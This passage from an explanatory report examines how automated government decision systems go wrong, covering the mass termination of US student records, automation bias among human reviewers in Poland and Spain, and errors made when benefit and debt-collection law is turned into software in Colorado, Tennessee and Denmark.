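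That is considerably more than Jonas had, and it was enough to read how a case had ended. Patel's entry concerned a reckless driving charge and noted that the case had been dismissed. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a graduate of the University of Texas at Arlington, was in the database because of a misdemeanour shoplifting charge. Her entry in the spreadsheet read "DISMISSED", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's March 2026 *Memorandum Opinion* in her case.

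Under the federal regulation on student status, a conviction counts as a failure to maintain status if it is for a violent crime that can carry more than a year in prison. Working without authorisation and giving DHS false information are also grounds, but being in the NCIC database is not. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged.

Watson agreed that such entries would not justify a termination by themselves. He said his staff had done a "case-by-case review" and sorted the hits by charge and outcome, and later that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history". That may well be accurate, but sorting records by charge is a different task from deciding whether a student has failed to maintain status, and Watson described no step in which anyone compared a record with the regulation.

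It is also hard to find evidence that the review changed any results. Watson testified that all the names came back from the State Department, some with newly revoked visas and the others with visas that had already expired. A government witness in Bushireddy's case estimated that DHS had terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. Since 5,500 is fewer than the 6,400 names referred, some students may have avoided termination. But both figures are approximate, and the American Institute of Physics' *Details on the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative"*, last updated in March 2026, says it is still unclear whether individual review spared anyone.

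After students began to sue, the government ran another quality check. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the check had found 23 false matches, which the government had corrected. That is an error rate of about 0.4% across 5,500 terminations, a good result for matching on this scale. But the check tested only whether the student and the person in the crime database were the same. It would not have flagged Patel's case, because the dismissed charge was his.

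The 23 false matches were case errors, but treating a dismissed charge as a failure to maintain status was a rule error, which more time for checking identities would not have exposed. Some of the other students may have had convictions serious enough to justify termination, but there is no sign that anyone applied the test to identify them.

At one minute per match, a basic legal check of all 6,400 matches would have taken about 18 reviewer-days, or one to two days for Watson's staff. Reviewers would have looked only for a conviction and set aside every student without one. This would have removed Patel and Bushireddy from the list, though it would not have settled harder cases, such as whether a particular offence counted as violent.

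Another mistake came from the form used to enter the terminations in SEVIS, which required staff to choose a reason from a drop-down list. Patel's lawyer read out the reason on Patel's record as "failure to maintain status, criminal hit and/or visa revocation". Walker conceded that this was not necessarily the right description. He said he had no first-hand information, but his best guess was that staff had picked a catch-all option because only that one had a text field where they could mention the database hit. He did not know whether an employee or a contractor had made the choice.

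Neither half of the description fitted Patel well. The government accepted that he was in lawful status, and the State Department had found no visa to revoke, because he had entered on a tourist visa that expired after he became a student. The wording still mattered because, according to DHS's own website, there was no grace period after a termination for violating status. A more careful employee might have noticed the problem but would still have had to pick from the same list.

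### What termination meant, and what the courts decided

The government argued that this mattered less than it seemed, because terminating a SEVIS record did not end a student's lawful status. Walker told the court that Patel had been lawfully present throughout. He described the termination as an "investigative red flag" that a university or another agency could follow up, and said it was up to the university whether Patel could attend classes.

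Students faced consequences before anyone had looked into the doubts the software raised, whereas that account implies a decision with delayed effect, in which the check comes first. On its website, DHS told students terminated for a status violation to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. In NPR's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, a recent graduate said he had been forced to resign from his job at the Florida Department of Revenue. He believed the cause was a single traffic charge that a court had quickly dismissed.

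Reyes suggested that the government could have avoided this by sending the universities the students' names and asking them to check, or by writing to Patel, whose lawyers would have replied that he was in status. Either letter would have delayed the effect until someone who knew the facts had answered. Patel's lawyer, who represented about 125 students, said none of them had received notice beforehand.

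Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument about status when she decided Bushireddy's case on 18 March 2026. She noted that ICE had given "failing to maintain status" as its reason, and that under the State Department's own manual, SEVIS is the definitive record of student status. She also asked why ICE would have carried out mass terminations if they had no effect. She held that terminating Bushireddy's record was "arbitrary and capricious", the American legal standard for agency action that lacks a reasoned basis, and barred the government from terminating it again for any reason not found in statute or regulation. She followed the reasoning of a decision in Patel's case three weeks earlier.

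By then ICE had long since reversed the terminations. The government announced on 25 April 2025 that it would restore the records, after students had filed at least 60 lawsuits and judges had ruled against it in dozens of them. The next day it issued a new policy that allows ICE to terminate a record once the State Department has revoked the student's visa. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Developments following SEVIS record reactivations*, the mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026.

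A nationwide injunction, which a federal judge in California granted in May 2025 and narrowed in August, also protects the students affected. Its current text, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025), forbids the government to arrest them without new information unrelated to the original terminations. The government also needs the court's approval to undo a reinstatement on grounds outside the regulation if the student is still maintaining status. The case is ongoing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. In Massachusetts, a judge ruled on 20 March 2026 that a higher education group's challenge could go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

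The State Department had revoked roughly 3,000 visas based on the matches, and it did not reinstate them after the records were restored. Those students may stay and finish their courses, but if they go home they cannot return without a new visa. Bushireddy's SEVIS record will continue to show both the termination and the restoration, because ICE cannot delete a record's history.

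## How well people catch a computer's mistakes

Suppose the agency hires more staff, so Jonas has ten minutes for each file instead of 29 seconds. Five of the 500 proposals in his queue are based on another person's payroll record. Ten minutes is enough to find the mistake in any one of them, but he will probably still miss some.

### How a reviewer misses an error

Jonas sees the word "stop" on the screen before he reads anything else. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Jonas therefore reads the file to see whether a stop looks reasonable. A payment of 900 above the usual wage makes it look reasonable, so he may never compare the dates of birth.

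Errors are also rare. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, Jonas reads about 99 correct ones for each mistake, so checking can seem to him like a waste of time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading benefit files is a different task, but people doing it have the same reason to stop looking.

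Jonas's queue now lasts more than two working weeks, and people's attention falls during a long run of similar work. Norman Mackworth, who studied the vigilance of radar operators for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

When he does notice something odd, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. He can confirm a stop with one click, but refusing it may mean calling an employer, writing down a reason and explaining to his supervisor why he finished fewer files than his colleagues.

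Finally, the official who reviews the software's proposals seldom learns whether he was right. If he approves a proposal that wrongly stops a woman's supplement, she may appeal to another department months later, or give up. If he refuses a proposal, his supervisor can see it the same day. Most of the feedback he gets therefore concerns decisions where he disagreed with the software.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

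From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. GISWatch reports that a clerk interviewed each person at a computer and the program scored each entry from 0 to 8. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the software put 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

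Clerks could refuse the computed profile, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, though the fear of punishment that the Dutch authority describes also played a part. The Polish labour ministry had contributed to the problem by wanting the tool only to advise staff, but also wanting decisions to be more uniform across the country.

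Some clerks disagreed with the software despite the low override rate. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study these offices. It found that some clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and sometimes worked around it instead. If a clerk picks one of the 22 answers to get the profile they think is right, the outcome changes but the statistics show no override.

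Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. A police officer fills in a form, the software adds up the weighted answers, and the resulting risk level determines how much police protection the woman gets. The officer can accept the level or change it.

Officers agree with the software about 95% of the time, according to the Interior Ministry's report *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, which takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeats it in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Officials were still giving about the same figure in 2024, according to a New York Times investigation published in Malaysia by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The reports that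 repeat the 2014 figure don't give the number of assessments behind it. Police had made more than 7,115,000 assessments by January 2025, according to the Spanish government's security secretariat (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). If officers agreed with the software 95% of the time throughout, they changed about 356,000 of those assessments.

Two features of VioGén make the rate hard to interpret. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the software has exaggerated the danger cannot override it. The rule is deliberate, because giving a woman more protection than she needs is a less serious mistake than giving her too little. Officers may also redo the first form for up to 72 hours as they learn more, and a new answer can change the risk level without any recorded disagreement.

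The New York Times found a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated as at negligible or low risk. According to Eticas, about 87% of active cases in 2021, or some 60,500, were in those two categories. To override the right scores, officers would have had to pick out a very small number of women from tens of thousands with similar ratings. Women in the two categories made up a smaller share of those killed (56%) than of all cases, which suggests that the scores have some predictive value. The comparison is rough, because the killings and the cases come from different periods and police protection may have saved some women with high scores.

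### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate combines how often the software is wrong with how well the reviewers respond:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct results changed

The table shows three agencies that each review 10,000 proposals and override 90 of them.

| Errors by the software | Errors the reviewers catch | Correct results they change | Override rate | Wrong decisions afterwards |
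|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.9% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 0 | 0.9% | 1,910 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.9% | 100 |

The agency in the top row has good software and alert reviewers. In the middle row, one decision in five is wrong and the reviewers let almost all the errors through. In the bottom row, the software is excellent and the reviewers make its results worse. Poland's rate of just under 1% would fit any of the three agencies. Passive review is the most plausible explanation for Poland's rate, but only because of what clerks told researchers about how they worked.

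A higher rate would not settle the question either. Officials who overrode 10% of the proposals might be correcting a bad system's mistakes or adding mistakes to a good system's results. To tell which, the agency needs a way to identify wrong results that doesn't rely on the reviewers.

### What happens when researchers control the errors

An experimenter can decide in advance which results will be wrong and count how many the participants catch. An early example is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem that was visible on the instruments, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups had the same information, so the aid had changed how people looked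 for it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that is closer to casework than the students' flying task, because it tested professionals on written cases. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes for six cases. That is about twelve minutes a case, a little more than Jonas now has. Half of the doctors saw ordinary advice from ChatGPT, and the other half saw advice to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with the ordinary advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

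This is worrying because the doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew that such systems make mistakes. The sample is small, however. Half of the flawed group's cases also contained an error, far more than a usable system would produce, and doctors who saw one obvious mistake might have become suspicious of the rest. An official who sees one error in a hundred files has less reason to be suspicious, so the trial may understate the problem in routine work.

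Language models also leave things out, and these omissions are hard to notice. For example, a model's summary of an asylum case for the Home Office could omit a fact that supports the claim. A caseworker could check every sentence in the summary against the interview and find no errors. To notice the omission, she would have to read the whole interview, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

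Public officials do not always defer to computers more than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, 904 people from outside the civil service were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory benefit-fraud software had made them more alert to discrimination.

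Reviewers may still trust the software too much despite this result. Even if Jonas trusts the word "stop" no more than he would trust a note from an experienced colleague, that may be more than he should. But the result does suggest that having a junior official draft the proposals instead of the software would not solve the problem.

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look defensible on its own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The researchers then discussed the results with some participants in interviews and workshops.

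EU Policy Lab (2025) reports in the Commission's summary that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Using the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice". Both can be true, because people can ignore good and bad advice equally often. If so, the problem is more that they could not tell which recommendations to trust than that they trusted the computer too much.

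Training that warned participants about automation bias would make them follow the fair system less often too, so their own biases would have more influence on the outcome.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on the subject. He concluded that the "vast majority of research" suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies may therefore make faulty systems look safe. This is a strong criticism of legislators who assume that oversight works, but reviewers do catch some mistakes. In the flying experiment, students with the computer aid noticed more than half of the problems it missed, and the identity checks on the American student records appear to have removed thousands of mismatches.

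### Remedies

If the word "stop" anchors Jonas, the agency can hide it until he has made his own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals while a simulated AI made suggestions. Some participants had to choose first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. In all three groups, people followed wrong suggestions less often than people whose screen simply showed the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

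An agency would also object that an official who decides every case from scratch saves no time. It could instead hide the proposal in one file in 20, chosen at random, so that Jonas would decide 25 of his 500 files independently. If he stops supplements much less often in those files than in the rest of the queue, the proposals are probably influencing him. Because 25 files is a small sample, the agency would need to combine his results with his colleagues'.

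Planting errors, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests, makes mistakes less rare. Adding ten wrong files to Jonas's queue raises the number of errors from five in 500 to 15 in 510, or from 1% to about 3%. Because the agency knows the correct answers for the planted files, it can also give him feedback the same afternoon. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a related idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk of missing a mistake.

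Ten planted files are too few to measure how well one person catches errors. If Jonas catches eight of them, his true catch rate could plausibly be from under a half to nearly 100%. Across a team of twenty, 200 planted files would give a useful estimate of the team's catch rate, but only for the kinds of error that managers thought to plant. For example, a manager who has not noticed that the code omits the "good reason" test will not plant a file in which that test matters.

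Many systems also require reasons in a way that discourages correction. Officers who use VioGén have to confirm that they agree with its result or explain why they disagree, so only disagreement requires an explanation. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* points out that these explanations can help the ministry improve the system. The agency could ask Jonas for a short reason whether he agrees or disagrees, but it would achieve very little if he could just enter "checked" instead of, for example, naming the document that shows the payment belongs to Mara.

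How well people catch a computer's mistakes also depends on what their supervisors hold them responsible for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants using a computer aid made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, staff feared having to answer for their overrides. An agency encourages Jonas to confirm decisions if it questions him only about his refusals.

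There is little field evidence that giving reviewers more time helps, though it is the most obvious remedy. AlgorithmWatch's account of Poland gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but Eticas had no data on how this affected the women. Jonas needs enough time to check a fact, but he might not use extra time for checking if "stop" were still the first thing he saw and refusing were still the harder choice.

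### Officials without software

So far, this section has compared human reviewers with one who catches every mistake. Officials who decided these cases alone, before automation, also made mistakes. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, documented this for American asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the cases could explain part of that 83-percentage-point gap, but are very unlikely to explain all of it.

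Software can also be more accurate on average. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Green acknowledges this research but points out that many of the algorithms governments use have had high error rates and biases against women, minorities and poorer people.

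In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered several possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the individual attention a decision requires. He argued that none of them justifies a general right of this kind. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

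A risk assessment system is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of some event go on to experience it. The Interior Ministry's figures for VioGén, reported by the New York Times, allow a rough check of this. About 8% of the women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. The two ratings are in the right order, but most people would not call an 8% risk negligible.

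The ministry has since changed the labels. The protocol that took effect in June 2025 abolished the lowest level, whose Spanish name meant that police saw no risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that this label was hard to reconcile with the later assaults, some of them serious, on women in this group. An officer reviewing one woman's form could not have made that correction, because it required data on many women and the authority to change the system. This is good evidence for Huq's view that the law should pay attention to how the machine performs as a whole.

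Daniel Martínez Cristóbal, who has studied automation bias among Spanish officials and judges, draws the opposite conclusion. He wants a "reserve of humanity" that would return qualitative analysis and empathy to public decisions. The experiments give some reason to doubt that legally requiring a human would be enough to produce either. But his argument is stronger where the statute itself asks for judgement. The director of Mara's agency has to decide whether to stop her payments even if she would lose the flat without them. No later event, like a new assault, would show whether the answer was correct, so calibration is not much help.

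Huq's right would also leave part of Mara's problem unsolved. A program could predict very accurately who has failed to report a pay rise without checking whether they had a good reason. To help her, a court would have to ask whether the software measured what the Act requires, as well as how often it was right. If courts read the right that broadly, it could help her more than a second official with the same manual would, because she could challenge the rule itself.

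The disagreement is partly about facts that an agency could test. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a reviewer who catches errors and a combination of person and machine that does better than either would alone. Few agencies publish evidence that would show whether their reviewers meet even the easier standard of catching errors.

For the housing supplement, the agency could divide files at random into three groups. Officials would decide the first group without seeing the software's proposals, software would decide the second, and officials would review the software's proposals in the third. None of these results would take effect during the trial. Experienced lawyers and caseworkers would then decide every file again without knowing the earlier result. They would contact the recipient where necessary and apply the Act instead of the agency's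 manual.

If the true rates of unlawful decisions were 2% in one group and 1% in another, the agency would need about 2,300 files per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deciding almost 7,000 files again, at one hour each, would take roughly five years for one person or three months for a team of twenty. That is about four times the 278 reviewer-days needed to review one run of 10,000 stops at ten minutes a file. But reviewing a run every week would take more than 14,000 reviewer-days a year, and the trial would take less than a tenth of that. The agency should count wrongful stops and wrongful payments separately, because a method that halves total errors could still increase wrongful stops and leave more people like Mara without their rent.

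## How law gets lost when it is turned into software

Priya's manual and the agency's software both omitted the words "without good reason". Such words can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, because policy staff, analysts and programmers each rewrite the rule for their own purposes, and every version can look like a fair summary of the one before it.

### From the statute to the screen

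Under the Act, the director may stop Mara's supplement if Mara has, without good reason, failed to report a rise in income within 14 days. A policy officer rewrites this rule for the staff manual: "Stop the supplement if the recipient has not reported the rise within 14 days. Refer disputed cases to a supervisor." This replaces the director's discretion with an instruction, and a good reason now matters only if the recipient disputes the decision.

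A business analyst then writes the requirements, the list of functions that the agency gives its software supplier. Requirements have to be testable, so she writes that the system must stop payment on the fifteenth day if no report has arrived. She leaves out the referral to a supervisor because people will do that part.

The programmer has to settle questions that neither document answers. The 14 days could run from the day Mara earned the money, the day it reached her account or the day she opened her payslip. He also has to decide how large an increase counts as a "rise", since an extra 5 might not. He may answer these questions quickly, without realising that they are legal ones.

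The available data also limit how law can be turned into software. Payroll records show when an employer paid someone, but may not show which weeks the payment covered. Australia's Robodebt scheme dealt with a similar gap by averaging annual income over fortnights.

Suppose a lawyer now reads the requirements and insists on restoring the exception. The programmer adds a field for it:

```
good_reason = "no"          # starting value in every file

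if days_without_report > 14 and good_reason == "no":
    stop_supplement()
```

The code now appears to contain the statutory test. But none of the agency's forms has a question about reasons, and the first letter Mara receives tells her that the payments have stopped. Since nobody ever changes "no" to "yes", the program behaves exactly like this one:

```
if days_without_report > 14:
    stop_supplement()
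```

The lawyer could read the first version and approve it. To find the fault, she would have to trace the field back through the forms and letters and discover that nothing ever fills it. The mistake is to treat "nobody has asked" as "no". A third value would avoid it:

```
good_reason = "unknown"     # starting value in every file

if days_without_report > 14:
    if good_reason == "unknown":
        write_to_recipient()
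    if good_reason == "no":
        refer_to_official()
```

This is much closer to the Act and restores the director's choice, but it is slower because somebody has to read the replies and decide whether each reason is good.

At the last step, Jonas's screen shows him Mara's usual wage, the extra 900, the number of days and the word "stop". If he refuses the proposal, he must choose an explanation from a menu: "wrong person", "already reported" or "not income". He could notice a wrong date of birth, but nothing on the screen shows him that the test is missing. If he telephones Mara anyway and hears about the hospital, he can refuse the proposal only by picking an explanation he knows is false.

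### Rules coded wrongly

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. Her evidence includes the state's own notes on software corrections, which record only the mistakes someone had found.

One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women on the ground that they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as giving food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

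These faults look more like carelessness than a hidden plan to cut benefits. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), say that programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. But an accidental fault can last long after people know about it. The Denver Post reported in May 2005 that cancer patients were losing Medicaid, and the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

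In Colorado, eligibility workers checked and finalised the system's results, yet the system still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Citron attributes this largely to automation bias, and argues that people should not overstate the difference between software that decides and software that recommends.

Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because some workers noticed the errors. While they waited for corrections, they entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. A workaround may get one family the right benefit, but it leaves false information in the file that the next reviewer may believe.

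The work was also laborious. A moderately complex application could require a worker to go through 80 screens, copying data by hand from one to another, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). A worker doing that has little attention left to check whether the software's rules match the statute. Colorado still uses the system, according to *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a briefing from the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an antipoverty group.

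Correct code can also become wrong when the law changes, as it did in Australia's jobseeker cancellations.

### Legal grounds that the software overlooks

Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility software had rules for every category of coverage, but often lacked the data to apply them. The state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people and launched the system in spring 2019. People can qualify under any of more than 40 categories, so someone who no longer qualifies under one may still qualify under another. In August 2024, after a trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge found that TennCare had not consistently considered every category before ending people's coverage.

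The trouble centred on people who had received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and older people with very little money. Two categories protect some of those who lose SSI when their Social Security income rises. One, for adults disabled since before age 22, excludes the Social Security benefits they receive through a parent from their counted income. The other, known as "Pickle" after the amendment that created it, excludes only the cost-of-living increases since the person's SSI ended.

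Michael Hill belonged in the first category, but the transfer of his record to TennCare's new system put him under Pickle. The software then counted too much of his income, found it too high and began to end his coverage. Anyone who checked the calculation against the Pickle rules would have found it correct. His sister appealed in May 2019, but TennCare did not put him in the right category until April 2020.

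Carlissa Caudill was still receiving SSI, which automatically qualified her for TennCare, but the system failed to recognise it. TennCare sent her a questionnaire that had no question about SSI. She wrote in the margin that she had advanced lung disease. TennCare ended her coverage anyway, and she avoided medical care for two months because she could not pay for it.

A human reviewer made the same kind of mistake in Patrick Guyton's case. In May 2023 TennCare told him that his coverage would soon end, because an employee had looked for a marker of his category in the "normal place" on the system and had not found it. A senior official testified that the employee should have looked elsewhere too. That criticism is fair, but employees will regularly make such mistakes if the system sometimes keeps the decisive fact in an unusual place. TennCare also overlooked a form on which Guyton's mother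 had explained why he qualified.

The state argued that the software did test every category, and that the errors came from inaccurate data, staff mistakes or other defects. The judge rejected this defence because the errors were TennCare's own, whether they arose in the code, the data or an employee's search. The test does not work for anyone whose marker is missing, just as Mara's good-reason field is useless if it always contains "no". TennCare did not properly load the markers for two categories until April 2023, and added questions about past SSI to its questionnaires only that September.

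The letters made the errors harder to discover. The software assembled them from standard passages, and every letter told the recipient that TennCare had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean that somebody had considered his disability category. The judge found these assurances untrue and misleading. A recipient who believes such a letter has no reason to mention a ground for coverage that was overlooked.

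The named plaintiffs' cases show how the errors arose, but they are weaker evidence of how common the errors were. The ruling covers only liability. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) states that the ruling is neither final nor appealable, and the National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the judge told the two sides to discuss remedies.

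### A system unfit for its legal task

Denmark's tax agency, SKAT, began using its debt-collection system, EFI, in 2013. EFI pursued debts people owed to public bodies, and could impose payment plans or take money from wages. In 2015 the tax ministry asked Kammeradvokaten, the law firm that advises the Danish government, to examine parts of the system.

Kammeradvokaten's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015) records that up-to-date documentation of the system barely existed, and that SKAT had no overall picture of the decisions its software made. The lawyers first had to work out what the system did from staff workshops, test cases and individual files. If the agency itself didn't know what its system decided, an official reviewing one case could hardly have known either.

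EFI, Denmark's automated debt collection system, imposed payment plans without first giving debtors a chance to comment. Danish law treats that hearing as an essential safeguard, so every such decision was presumptively invalid. A reviewer could have checked the debt and the instalments, found both correct and still missed that the hearing had been skipped.

EFI also collected debts that were too old to enforce. According to the system's records, 3.9% of all claims had passed the legal time limit, yet it automatically deducted them from money that public bodies owed the debtors. Unlike the Tennessee software, which had a rule but lacked the data, EFI had the expiry dates in its database but did not use them.

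SKAT tried to correct some faults by hand. For example, when a debtor sent in a household budget to show that an instalment was too high, the system could not process it and collection stopped. Staff processed the budgets instead, but by 2015 they had a backlog of about 4,000, some from June 2014, and were dealing with the newest first. Kammeradvokaten warned that the need for manual corrections was a considerable source of error.

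The firm's legal advice, *Notat om SKATs anvendelse af Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem (EFI) m.v* (2015), started from the principle that the same law applies whether or not an authority uses software. If the authority knows, or has good grounds to suspect, that a system is treating people unlawfully, it must fix the fault, correct the results by hand before they affect anyone, or stop using that function. SKAT therefore had to stop all automatic collection at once unless it could fix the faults or correct the results by hand in time. The firm did not think SKAT had to abandon the whole system, partly because many functions had no direct effect on debtors.

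This advice is demanding for human reviewers, because checking by hand can keep a faulty system lawful only if they know what the fault is and catch it before it causes harm. SKAT could not meet that condition. It suspended all automatic collection in September 2015, and the government decided to close EFI, as a ministerial answer to parliament confirms (*REU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 656*).

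*SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, an earlier report by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, judged SKAT's debt management between April 2013 and November 2014 unsatisfactory. It found that SKAT lacked correct data for collecting debts, and that people had known about some of the problems before the rollout.

The faults also left a backlog. Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015), the tax ministry's own account, counts 20.5 million claims, including 7.5 million whose legal status nobody could determine. The ministry estimated an 81% probability that these were enforceable, so most were probably valid, but it could not tell which. Checking them at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 950 years, assuming 360 minutes of checking a day and 220 working days a year. Nearly nine in ten had an estimated recoverable value of 2,000 kroner or less,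 and those averaged 316 kroner, so an hour of a lawyer's time would have cost more than most of them could bring in.

### When different people encode the same law

In experiments, people who encode the same law separately tend to produce different programs. This suggests that the difficulty is general, and that the problems in Colorado, Tennessee and Denmark were not just the result of unusually bad systems.

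Programmers can turn even a speed limit into very different software. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers a car's recorded speeds during an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits. Each wrote a program to issue tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

Both extremes are understandable. Some programmers allowed a margin above the limit, as a police officer might, and others did not. The programmers also had to decide whether a driver who stays above the limit for five minutes has committed one offence or hundreds. Results still varied, though less, among programmers who received a specification that lawyers had reviewed.

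These programmers had no legal training, so Witt, Huggins and colleagues tested people who did. *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021) describes a small, two-week test of encoding methods in which participants separately turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions became much more alike when they agreed on the key terms first. They still interpreted some provisions differently and encoded the text at different levels of detail, and the programming language caused some of the divergence.

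Agreement between coders is also weaker evidence that the code is correct than it seems, because two people working from Priya's manual could write identical programs that both omit the good-reason test. Witt and colleagues therefore separate checking whether the code is technically sound from checking whether it matches the meaning of the statute.

Including legal experts on a software team may not be enough to prevent legal errors. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues observed 15 teams turning a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Even in the mixed teams, misunderstandings between the two professions led to tools that mostly gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards harsher than the law required. The participants did not recognise their errors.

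Fifteen teams are too few to give a reliable error rate, and a government project has more time and testing. But the finding that people overlooked their own errors matters a good deal for review. If the team that wrote the program believes it is correct, it will probably repeat the same mistake in the training and the manual that Priya learns from.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Some legal rules keep their meaning when they are turned into software. A program can reliably apply a rule if the rule's conditions are clear, the agency holds accurate data on each of them, and no exception depends on anything outside those data. An age limit for a pension usually qualifies. The 14-day deadline can also qualify, once someone with legal authority has decided when the period starts.

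"Good reason" is an open standard, meaning that the statute leaves the decision-maker to judge which facts satisfy it. Sales's other examples include whether a person is "of good character" or a "danger to the community". He thinks AI is not currently well suited to such judgements, and notes that someone may always have a relevant circumstance that the system's makers did not anticipate.

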